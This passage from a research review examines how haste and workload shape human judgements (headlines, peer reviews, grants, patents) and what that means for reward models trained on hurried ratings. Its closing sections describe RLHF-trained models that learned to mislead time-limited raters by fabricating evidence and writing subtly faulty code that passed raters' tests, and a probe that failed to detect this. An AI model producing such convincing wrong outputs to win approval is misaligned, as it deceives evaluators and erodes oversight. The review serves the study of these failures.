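Participants also tended to believe headlines that suited their politics, a shortcut they used to the same extent in their hurried and unhurried answers. Compared with people who answered only once, however, hurried participants were more likely to reject true headlines that didn't suit their politics, and no more likely to reject true ones that did. This is weak evidence that haste increases partisan bias, because Bago and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis and the same people's first and second answers showed no such pattern.

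The hurried participants also had to remember dots, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) used only a deadline in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them true, and paid a small bonus for every correct judgement. One group had six seconds per headline and the other had no time limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the deadline and 72.7% without it.

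That is a small loss, but the deadline was also mild. In a pilot without time limits, the median response took 6.9 seconds, so a six-second limit removed less than a second from a typical judgement. A rater who gets three minutes for an hour's work has 95% less time than the work needs.

Sultan and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two influences on accuracy. Discrimination is how much more readily people call a headline true when it is true than when it is false. Response bias is their general tendency to call headlines true, whether or not they are. The deadline reduced discrimination but had no clear effect on response bias, so people rejected more true headlines and accepted more false ones. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the extra errors were mostly false headlines that people accepted.

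Their analysis also comes close to measuring surface weight and substance weight, because it estimates how strongly people's judgements depended on whether the headline was true, suited their politics, and felt familiar. The last column below shows each change divided by the estimate without a deadline.

| What moved the judgement | Strength with no deadline | Change with a six-second deadline (95% interval) | Proportion lost |
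|---|---|---|---|
| The headline's truth | 1.44 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) | 18% |
| Fit with the person's politics | 0.21 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) | 0% |
| Familiarity | 1.50 | −0.17 (−0.29 to −0.05) | 11% |

When people were rushed, the truth lost a larger share of its influence on their judgments than either cue did. They relied slightly less on familiarity and no more on the other cue, which contradicts the simplest version of the two-route account. Training depends on the balance between the cues and the truth, so if a reward model learned these weights, it would favor the cues slightly more than one that learned from unhurried people.

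The intervals are too wide to establish a tilt toward the cues. A uniform loss of about 15% would fit all three rows, which would happen if the deadline made people answer at random a little more often. Collecting more ratings would average out the random answers, but it would not correct a tilt toward the cues.

There is also some evidence that haste can increase the influence of familiarity. Sultan and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Pachur and Hertwig in which recognising a name, such as a city's, affected people's judgements more under time pressure. They suggest that a headline takes longer to recognise than a city's name, so people under a deadline may have to judge a headline before it feels familiar. If so, haste should increase reliance on cues that people notice at once, which probably include headings and length. A confident tone may take some reading to notice.

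### Seven seconds in daily life

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, moved the test out of the laboratory by sending 110 students in Germany three fresh news items a day for two weeks. Each student saw the original item, an AI paraphrase or an AI-written false version. Sometimes the item disappeared after seven seconds, and sometimes it stayed on the screen. Either way, students could take as long as they liked to rate how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 5.

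The seven-second limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and left those of true items almost unchanged. The gap between true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. This matches Bago and colleagues' finding, and it appeared even though students had unlimited time to think after the item disappeared. But they couldn't reread the item, so their ratings depended on memory as well as speed. Of the 110 students, 96 were women. All of them learned after each rating whether the item was false, and this feedback may have made them better at the task than ordinary readers.

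All three studies found that people with less time were worse at telling true from false. They are less informative about polish, because none of them varied how well written or formatted a headline was, and the two cues that Sultan and colleagues measured depend on the reader's own politics and memory. A policy can add headings more easily than it can make one answer feel familiar to every rater.

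Extra time also helped participants in a different way than it would help a rater. Unhurried participants could think longer about one or two sentences, but they had no long document in which to find the answer. The rater with the 30-page contract can find the right answer on page 26 if there is time to get there. A few more seconds with a headline improved accuracy by about three percentage points, and an hour with the contract could plausibly improve it much more.

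### When reporting an error means extra work

Raters can be short of effort as well as time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which were wrong. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

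Half the workers only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, so approving a figure was less work than rejecting it. The second group rejected fewer figures and missed more of the wrong ones.

The effect on overall quality was less clear, because the extra work also discouraged people from rejecting figures that were right. Raw accuracy was slightly higher in the group that had to supply corrections (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The requirement therefore shifted people towards approval more than it made them worse at the task. The harm from that shift depends on what share of the outputs is wrong and which kind of mistake is more serious. A rating form that asked for a written explanation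 only for low scores could push raters towards approval in the same way.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. Noticing a wrong figure would probably slow people down, especially if they then had to find the right one, so the similar times suggest that a typical worker gave every figure about the same attention and often didn't suspect the errors. Alternatively, some people may have stopped early because they found the mistake while others took longer to puzzle over it, and the two effects cancelled out.

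Workers also took the same time on average, 55 seconds, whether their own verdict was right or wrong. A developer who discarded the fastest ratings in this study would therefore have had little reason to expect that doing so would remove the missed errors.

Total time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data, but after the same kind of statistical adjustment, slower workers were more accurate. They missed fewer wrong figures but rejected more right ones. The researchers didn't assign these times, so the slower workers may have been more conscientious to begin with, and a time limit wouldn't necessarily make such workers careless.

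The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the reporting rules. Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to understand how they applied. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already trying or because few expected to win it.

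Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues that bears more directly on haste. People who worked with an AI system anchored more strongly on its suggestions when they had less time to decide. An AI's suggestion, like a polished summary shown to a hurried rater, is a ready-made answer that takes no effort to adopt. This finding is closer to the directional bias in the second link of the argument than anything in the headline experiments.

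### Longer reviews, higher marks

Experts might be harder to fool than online workers. A randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, tested whether people who reviewed papers there would give higher marks to peer reviews that were longer but no better. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, picked ten reviews of papers submitted to the conference and padded a copy of each. They repeated the summary in other parts of the form, copied in the submitted paper's abstract, and wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given by ticking boxes. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

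They then asked 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, to judge one review each. None had reviewed the paper themselves, but all received a copy of it. A random half saw the padded version of the review and the rest saw the original. The originals scored an average of 3.73 out of 7 for quality, and the padded versions averaged 4.29.

Evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, using a five-point scale. Goldberg and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluator of the padded review would rate it higher than a randomly chosen evaluator of the original would rate the original, counting ties as half. If padding had no effect, the result would be 50%.

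| What evaluators scored | Rise in average score | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

Coverage rose most, which may be partly because a form with something written in every box looks complete, and an evaluator might reasonably take coverage to mean just that. This doesn't explain the rise in the other scores, because copying out the abstract adds no support for a reviewer's criticisms and no advice for the authors. Those scores rose less, but padding increased all four by a statistically significant amount, so asking for separate scores on specific criteria didn't remove the bias.

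The rise also appeared among meta-reviewers, who are more senior, at 0.39 points compared with 0.58 among ordinary reviewers. With only 124 meta-reviewers, this difference could easily be chance.

A bias this modest could have a large effect on a trained model. If a reward model learned a 64% preference for padding, the formula from the first section would give the padded version a score advantage of about 0.58. With β = 0.25, a policy that was initially equally likely to write either version would then write the padded one 91% of the time. This is only an illustration, because each evaluator in the trial saw a single version, and raters who compare two answers side by side might notice that one is the other plus filler. Finding out whether reward models do learn to favour length requires data on the models themselves.

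The evaluators had volunteered for a study and knew their scores would have no consequences, so they may have taken less care than they would in a real decision. They were also judging work about a paper they hadn't reviewed. Both conditions make them more like paid raters, who often judge answers on subjects they haven't studied and never see what happens to their scores.

Experts who rate peer reviews don't seem to ignore substance altogether, though they can also give weight to length. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious medical paper with known flaws and asked editors to rate the resulting reviews. The editors' ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had caught.

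The same study found a larger bias that more reading time probably wouldn't reduce. Authors who evaluated reviews of their own papers gave higher marks to those that recommended acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that people other than the paper's authors had rated about equally. The favourable review scored 1.41 points higher on the 7-point scale, two and a half times the effect of padding. Ignorance of the work can't explain this, because authors know their own papers well. Users show a similar bias when they rate a chatbot's answer more highly because it agrees with them.

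### Grant panels without the proposals

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) ran roughly the reverse of the NeurIPS trial, removing text that was supposed to be valuable instead of adding text that had no value. In its 2018 Vidi competition, researchers in the social sciences and humanities applied for grants of €800,000. NWO recruited a second set of panellists, whose scores didn't affect the funding, and gave a random half of them only each applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the project. The other half also got the full proposal.

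There was no independent measure of which projects deserved the money, so the experiment measured agreement with the regular panellists, who had read everything. When two applications were compared, second-panel members who had the full proposals agreed with a regular panellist on which was better 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those without the proposals and 50% expected by chance. The difference of 3.7 percentage points between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The scores given by members without the proposals were also no further from the regular panellists' scores than those given by members who had them.

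The panellists may well have been judging by CV all along, since the CV is quick to read and counted for 40% of the official score. In that case, it works like a surface cue that panellists use in place of the proposal. But a CV may also be good evidence. If strong researchers tend to write strong proposals, a panellist who has seen the CV can guess most of what the proposal would add, and would lose little by ignoring it.

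Alternatively, the panellists may have read the proposals carefully but disagreed about what made one good. When both panellists had the full text, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53.4% of the time, barely more than chance. In the worked model, findings this noisy deserve little weight. More reading time would then help only if it brought panellists closer to agreement, and a second reading may not reduce disagreements about which research matters. A factual question, such as the notice period in a contract, is different because a reader can find a definite answer.

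The experiment may also have been too imprecise to detect a real effect. Even with the full proposals, agreement between the regular and second panels was only 8.9 percentage points above chance, so there wasn't much agreement to lose. Losing 3.7 of those points would remove about two fifths of it, which would matter a good deal if the loss were real. With only 41 people on the second panels, the experiment couldn't rule that out. Finding no detectable change in the rankings is therefore much weaker than finding that proposals make no difference.

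The summary may also have contained much of what a panellist would have taken from the full proposal, and the experiment covered only the first stage of the competition, before outside experts assessed the applications. The result therefore supports screening applicants on short documents at that stage more than it supports doing without proposals altogether.

### Hurried experts

The headline experiments vary people's time but test lay people, while the NeurIPS and NWO experiments test experts without varying their time. Panellists without the proposals had less to read, but nobody gave them a deadline. Using these results to argue that short deadlines make expert raters favour padded work requires assuming that haste would increase the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found. This is plausible, because a hurried reader has less chance to notice that a paragraph repeats an earlier one. But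 the bias appeared without an experimental deadline, so it might be about the same size under pressure. The evaluators could also have been rushing by choice, like the lawyers in JudgmentBench, who typically spent about two minutes on each comparison when they could have spent twenty.

Sultan and colleagues cite 2018 work by Trueblood and colleagues on how speed and bias affect experts and novices who interpret medical images. They describe the evidence on time pressure and response bias across tasks as mixed. Recognising an abnormal cell also differs from checking a long argument, where the decisive mistake may be on a page the expert hasn't reached.

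A trial that combined the two kinds of experiment could start from a single long report. The researchers would make four versions of it, with or without a planted serious error and with plain or polished formatting and prose. They would give each expert one version and, at random, either ten minutes or two hours to judge it. The score gap between polished and plain versions would measure how much weight experts give to surface, and the gap between sound and flawed versions would measure how much they give to substance. If haste only led some experts to score at random, both gaps should shrink in about the same proportion. If it made experts rely more on looks, the gap for the planted error should shrink much more than the gap for polish, which might even grow.

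## Records from overloaded reviewers, grant panels and patent examiners

Institutions that judge papers, grant applications and patents have records of how experts judge when work piles up. The records cover real decisions by experts, some of whom had much less time than others. But nobody assigned the time at random, so busy experts may have judged differently for reasons other than lack of time.

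### How heavy the load is

*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers said on AAAI's blog that they were worried when the count passed 30,000 abstracts. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, reported 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. It apparently received about 60,000 for 2027, but that figure comes from a social media post (Hiemstra, 2026) and may include papers that ICLR will reject on formal grounds.

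More submissions don't necessarily mean more work for each reviewer. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people while submissions doubled, so there were fewer papers per member. The average reviewer may be less expert, though, because a conference that triples its committee in a year probably has to recruit less experienced people. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If the same people had to write four reviews for each of 60,000 submissions, they would write about thirteen each.

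The growth also varies by field. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimates in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* that between a quarter and half of economics working papers now show signs of AI writing, but finds that submissions to the field's journals and conferences have grown less dramatically.

It is less clear how much the number of grant applications has grown since AI writing tools spread. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on the work involved, drawn from surveys of applicants and reviewers for two UK research councils. The surveys ended in June 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. Lead applicants typically spent 25 days on an application, and applicants bore 89% of the cost of the whole process. AI tools that save some of those days reduce the work of applying, which in Bergstrom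 and Gross's model attracts more applications.

UK reviewers reported spending a median of five hours on each application, a hundred times the three minutes that some of Google's raters had. Only 13% of the reviewers replied, and the conscientious ones may have been more likely to do so. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* (Bendiscioli, 2019) gives an older figure of 3.9 hours for the US National Science Foundation in 2015, but the funders and questions were different, so the two figures can't show whether reviewers have become more or less hurried. Hours may also be a less reliable measure of reviewers' effort than they used to be, because more than half of researchers in a survey cited by Verma said they had used AI tools while reviewing.

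Unlike a rater who loses pay by skipping a task, an academic can refuse to review. Bendiscioli cites a survey in which more than 40% of researchers said they decline requests for lack of time. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers, at least 73 of whom had turned down three or more journal invitations in the past year. They still wrote an estimated 25 to 32 reviews each. Refusing saves one reviewer time but passes the work to someone else. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) cites research on biomedical journals in which a fifth of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviewing.

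Of the 120 software engineering reviewers, 110 said their workload stopped them from writing better reviews, and 82 said other people's reviews of the same papers were often shallow or very short. But 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high in quality. People may blame workload for faults that have other causes, and 64 said they received papers too far from their expertise.

Moreno, who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, warns that reviewers under pressure may comment on presentation and miss weaknesses in the method. This is the second step in the argument, but the evidence for it here is one editor's impression. Testing it requires a measure of workload that doesn't depend on how busy people feel.

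### Busier grant reviewers gave lower marks

In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023) studied 3,156 applications to a Canadian health research programme between 2014 and 2017. In the first phase, usually four or five reviewers rated each applicant's leadership, vision, productivity and impact, using a CV and a two-page summary. Each reviewer had 5 to 20 applications, with an average of 12.6.

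An applicant's rating was 0.42 points lower (95% interval 0.08 to 0.76) for each extra application their reviewers had on average. Ratings averaged 85, with a standard deviation of 10.5. Having reviewers with fifteen applications each instead of ten would therefore lower an applicant's rating by about two points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The variance among ratings of the same applicant also rose by 4.9% with each extra application, which compounds to about 27% for five.

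The extra disagreement matters more than the lower marks, because it makes each rating less informative. Lower marks alone needn't distort what a reward model learns from comparisons, since an equal deduction from every answer cancels out.

Reviewers also ranked their applications from best to worst, and workload had no statistically significant effect on those ranks. But harsher marking would hardly show up in the ranks, because a reviewer's ranks average out to the middle of the list however harsh the reviewer is. The estimated increase in disagreement was about 5% per extra application for ranks too, but the margin of error included zero.

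In the second phase, different reviewers assessed the research plans of the 1,096 applicants who passed the first. None of the workload estimates was statistically significant, but all were too imprecise to rule out effects as large as those in the first phase.

The number of applications is also only a stand-in for time. A reviewer with twenty applications may have spent longer on each one than a reviewer with five. Committee chairs chose the reviewers, so those with long lists may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Tamblyn and colleagues estimated the effect of workload on eight outcomes and found only two significant results, so chance could explain some of the pattern.

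Even if the effect is real, it can't show whether busy reviewers relied more on surface cues. One could test this by checking whether an applicant's H-index, a citation-based score that a reviewer can look up in seconds, counted for more when reviewers had more applications. Tamblyn and colleagues tested whether the H-index's effect depended on the applicant's age or sex, but they don't report the same test for workload.

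### Ten minutes per proposal

*Studying grant decision-making*, by van den Besselaar, Sandström and Schiffbaenker (2018), examines the 2014 competition for European Research Council Starting Grants, worth €1.5 million to €2 million each. Twenty-five panels discussed about 3,200 applications in roughly two days, leaving less than ten minutes for each. The paper assumes that this workload influenced the panels' decisions but never tests whether it did.

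The researchers counted different kinds of words in the reviews of 3,030 applications. In the first phase, the strongest predictor of a low score was the frequency of negations, such as "don't" and "can't". The researchers concluded that panels mainly looked for weak points to justify rejection rather than for the most promising ideas. Panellists' scores for the applicant and for the project also had a correlation of 0.87, so they may not have judged the two separately.

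Van den Besselaar and colleagues attribute this behaviour partly to haste. They cite psychological research on time pressure, and panel members they interviewed said time was short. But they didn't compare busy panels with less busy ones, although caseloads typically ranged from 80 to 250 applications. Together, the panels had to reject almost nine in ten applications, which would encourage panellists to look for faults however much time they had. Also, the ten minutes covered only the discussion, after panellists had read the applications and written reviews.

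Another of the study's hypotheses was that hurried panels' judgements would be only weakly related to supposedly objective measures, such as citations and the standing of the journals in which applicants had published. The correlations between these measures and the wording of the reviews were weak to moderate. But a journal's name is a surface cue that panellists relying on shortcuts might follow closely, so a weak correlation could just as well mean that the panellists gave it little weight.

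### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

The strongest evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application and reduces them when the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these reductions to study the effect of review time. Their working paper, which became a journal article in 2017, covers about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

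An examiner reads the application and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that describe similar inventions. The examiner then decides, among other things, whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes particularly long, because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents and explain why doing so would have been obvious. The whole examination takes 19 hours on average.

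The table shows how the same examiners' decisions changed as they were promoted. The hours are for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the fields where examiners get the most time. The changes in the grant rate cover all fields and are in percentage points.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with grade 7 | Same comparison, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
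| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| 13, with partial authority to sign decisions | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

The office granted 68% of all applications, so even the smaller estimated change is substantial. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as many hours as a grade 7 examiner, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

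Examiners also seem to have checked less. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an overall average of 45%. The share of prior-art citations that came from the examiner instead of the applicant fell by 4.0 points, from an average of 55%. The citation share is only a rough measure of searching and covers only successful applications. Still, both changes support the first link in the argument, that people with less time check less. The time limit seems to have mattered for patent examiners even at 10 to 23 hours per application, whereas the lawyers in JudgmentBench left most of their time unused.

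### Was it really the time?

Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result can't simply reflect lenient people getting promoted more often. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within each technical group, so senior examiners shouldn't receive better inventions. As a check, they looked at the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner can't influence. That share rose by about four percentage points between grades 7 and 11 but barely changed after that, so the comparison is more trustworthy for the later promotions.

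The effect of experience is harder to separate from that of promotion, because examiners gain both over time. But grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if an examiner stayed at the same grade. Examiners' grant rates were about seven percentage points lower by their ninth year at grade 14 than when they reached it. This pattern fits examiners who lose time, check less, and then learn to work faster; a steady drift towards leniency wouldn't produce it. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern, because examiners could get pay rises within a grade, where they kept the same hours and granted fewer patents over time.

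Weaker supervision is the most serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions in the table also give examiners more power to approve their own decisions. After adjusting for experience, those two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points but only about a fifth of the hours lost since grade 7. The extra authority could explain this imbalance, but so could the lost time, if losing an hour does more harm when fewer hours are left. The grant rate also rose at earlier promotions that didn't change examiners' formal authority, but those increases are small after adjusting for experience.

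The rise and fall within grades is better evidence that examiners weren't merely slacking than the drop in obviousness rejections. For supervision to explain the rise and fall, supervisors would have to relax their checks at each promotion and then gradually tighten them again. Frakes and Wasserman argue that slacking wouldn't clearly explain why obviousness rejections fell the most, but this is unconvincing because people who want to avoid work might well skip the most laborious part first.

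### Were the extra patents bad ones?

If hurried examiners grant patents they would otherwise have rejected, the average quality of granted patents should fall. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so Frakes and Wasserman used renewals as one measure of a patent's value. Four years after issue, the renewal rate was about 22 percentage points lower for patents from grade-14 examiners than for patents from grade-7 examiners. After eight years, the gap was 42 points.

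The eight-year gap is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply that examiners grant about 54% of applications at grade 7 and 73% at grade 14, so about a quarter of grade-14 patents are extra. Even if owners abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points. Another possible cause is examiners' growing experience, which the renewal estimates don't separate from promotion.

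Other measures changed much less. Patents from grade-14 examiners received about 6% fewer citations from later patents than those from grade 11, but roughly as many as those from grade 7. Renewal also measures commercial value better than legal validity, since owners may let a valid patent lapse because nobody wants the product, or keep an invalid one to threaten competitors. The evidence that examiners with less time grant more patents is therefore stronger than the evidence that the extra patents are invalid.

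### What happens if the judge finds nothing

By law, the Patent Office must presume that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant it. When examiners don't have time to finish a search, their errors therefore favour applicants in general, including those whose applications don't look impressive. Frakes and Wasserman didn't measure how well the applicants wrote.

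The grant competitions had no such presumption. Money was limited, and an application needed a strong case to be funded. The busier Canadian reviewers gave lower marks, whereas the busier patent examiners approved applications more often. Haste may push people towards the verdict that needs less justification, but these two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

What a hurried rater of model outputs does by default depends on the task. If the rater must either approve an answer or report an error, approving is usually easier, as it was for workers in Beck and colleagues' study who had to correct any figure they rejected. The rater would then behave like a hurried patent examiner and accept more wrong answers.

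A rater comparing two answers can't choose both, but may still presume that each is correct until an error turns up. If the rater has no time to find one, both answers appear correct and the rater must choose on other grounds. Headings and a confident tone can then decide the result. A presumption that would help all patent applicants about equally can therefore favor the better-looking answer in a comparison.

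A scoring form could reverse the default by giving credit only when the rater finds evidence for a claim. Hurried raters would then mark down correct answers whose evidence was hard to find. Training on those marks would reward answers that displayed their evidence prominently, even if that evidence was weak.

### When complex writing stopped being a good sign

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), focuses on how authors write. It uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without formal publication, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

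One study of preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN used a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. It looked for the AI's vocabulary in later abstracts to identify papers written with AI help. After an author's work first showed signs of AI help, the author's output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors whose work showed none. The tools may not have caused the whole increase, because researchers in a productive spell might also be more likely to try AI.

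The study measures writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. It uses publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for a paper's quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The study found the same reversal for promotional language.

Publication by a fixed date is a poor measure for recent preprints, which had little time to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting. They also checked their result using reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a conference that releases reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and found the same reversal.

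They conclude that complex writing has lost its value as a sign of good research. When such prose took effort and command of the subject, it could help a reviewer guess a paper's quality. AI can now produce it for a weak paper as easily as for a strong one. In the worked model, this corresponds to a larger error in the surface cue, so a sensible reviewer should give it less weight.

But if the cue had merely become worthless, it would have no relationship with publication, and the study found a negative one. Weaker researchers may have relied more heavily on AI, so that the papers with the most complex writing tended to contain the weakest research. Alternatively, reviewers may have recognised the style and marked papers down for it regardless of their content, which would replace one surface cue with another.

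Both explanations count against the idea that elaborate prose simply fooled the reviewers. If it had, the more complex AI-assisted papers should have done better, but they did worse. Some of them could still have fooled reviewers. The study measures quality by the reviewers' own decisions, so a weak paper that deceived them would count as a good one. For the same reason, the study can't fully support its claim that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. That would require an independent assessment of the research.

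Kusumegi and colleagues say they "do not provide causal identification". They couldn't observe who used AI, and they ran their detector only on abstracts, where it probably missed AI text that authors had edited heavily. The positive relationship among papers without signs of AI help is also ambiguous, because complex prose may have impressed reviewers or better research may take more complicated language to describe.

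The study doesn't compare busy reviewers with less busy ones, and its data end before the recent surge in submissions, so it can't show how reviewers would treat elaborate prose if they had less time to read the research it describes. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that as writing becomes less informative, reviewers may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. A person comparing two chatbot answers usually can't do that, because the same model often wrote both. Distrusting text that sounds AI-written wouldn't help either, because that would apply to every answer the rater sees.

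## Training experiments with raters who cannot check fully

Hurried raters may give surface cues more weight, but this changes a model only if the reward reflects that weighting and optimisation amplifies it. Researchers can test this by training a model on imperfect judgements and comparing its outputs with the truth.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a reading task and a programming task. They then paid people to judge the outputs under a time limit. People approved more outputs after training, but the share that were correct barely changed.

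### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A typical passage has about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and takes about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. For each question, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The right answer came from three to five people with no time limit, and the alternative was the wrong answer with the most votes.

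The programming task used problems from the APPS collection. Each problem comes with unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input. The problems averaged 34 tests each, and a program had to pass every test for its problem to count as correct.

The people who judged the final outputs didn't supply the training reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a task-specific reward model, fitted to ratings from an earlier study of AI debate whose raters had no time limit. They trained another on a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Visitors may spend only about a minute on a vote, so haste may have affected this second reward model, but nobody measured how much.

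The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated human checking. In a pilot study, people tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 for any other. People's verdicts correlated more closely with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

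### Judging against the clock

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer, as little as some of Google's raters had. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

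| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

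The raters made no less effort after the model was trained. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The time limit therefore seems to have mattered here, unlike for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. However, the programming task had only ten raters, and its result was barely statistically significant on this check (p = 0.049).

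In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for being correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Whether training makes wrong answers convincing therefore seems to depend on what the reward favours.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of time because everyone who judged a given task had the same limit. If raters had half an hour, some of the 24-point rise in false positives on the reading task might disappear, or the rise might persist because the arguments were good enough to mislead even a careful reader.

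### Removing the errors that people catch

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions became more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The untrained model argued vaguely for the wrong answer, while the trained model supported the same answer with fabricated statistics about the benefits to national economies, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The untrained model also sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the gaps in its reasoning were harder to spot.

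Raters had good reason to look for contradictions and irrelevant evidence, which are quick to find and usually indicate a bad answer. Training seems to have removed many of these errors but left the ones that raters can find only by reading the passage carefully.

The programs changed in a similar way. Raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its faulty programs could also pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

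The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed. The programs looked worse, if anything, but a rater with ten minutes was less likely to find their faults. This complicates the idea that hurried ratings make models write polished work.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance here.

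### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the experiment's code and found that much of the information needed to answer the reading questions was missing during training. Neither reward model received the story, so each had almost no basis for scoring a true argument about it above a plausible one. The original paper doesn't discuss this, although the story is absent from an appendix table of the reward models' inputs.

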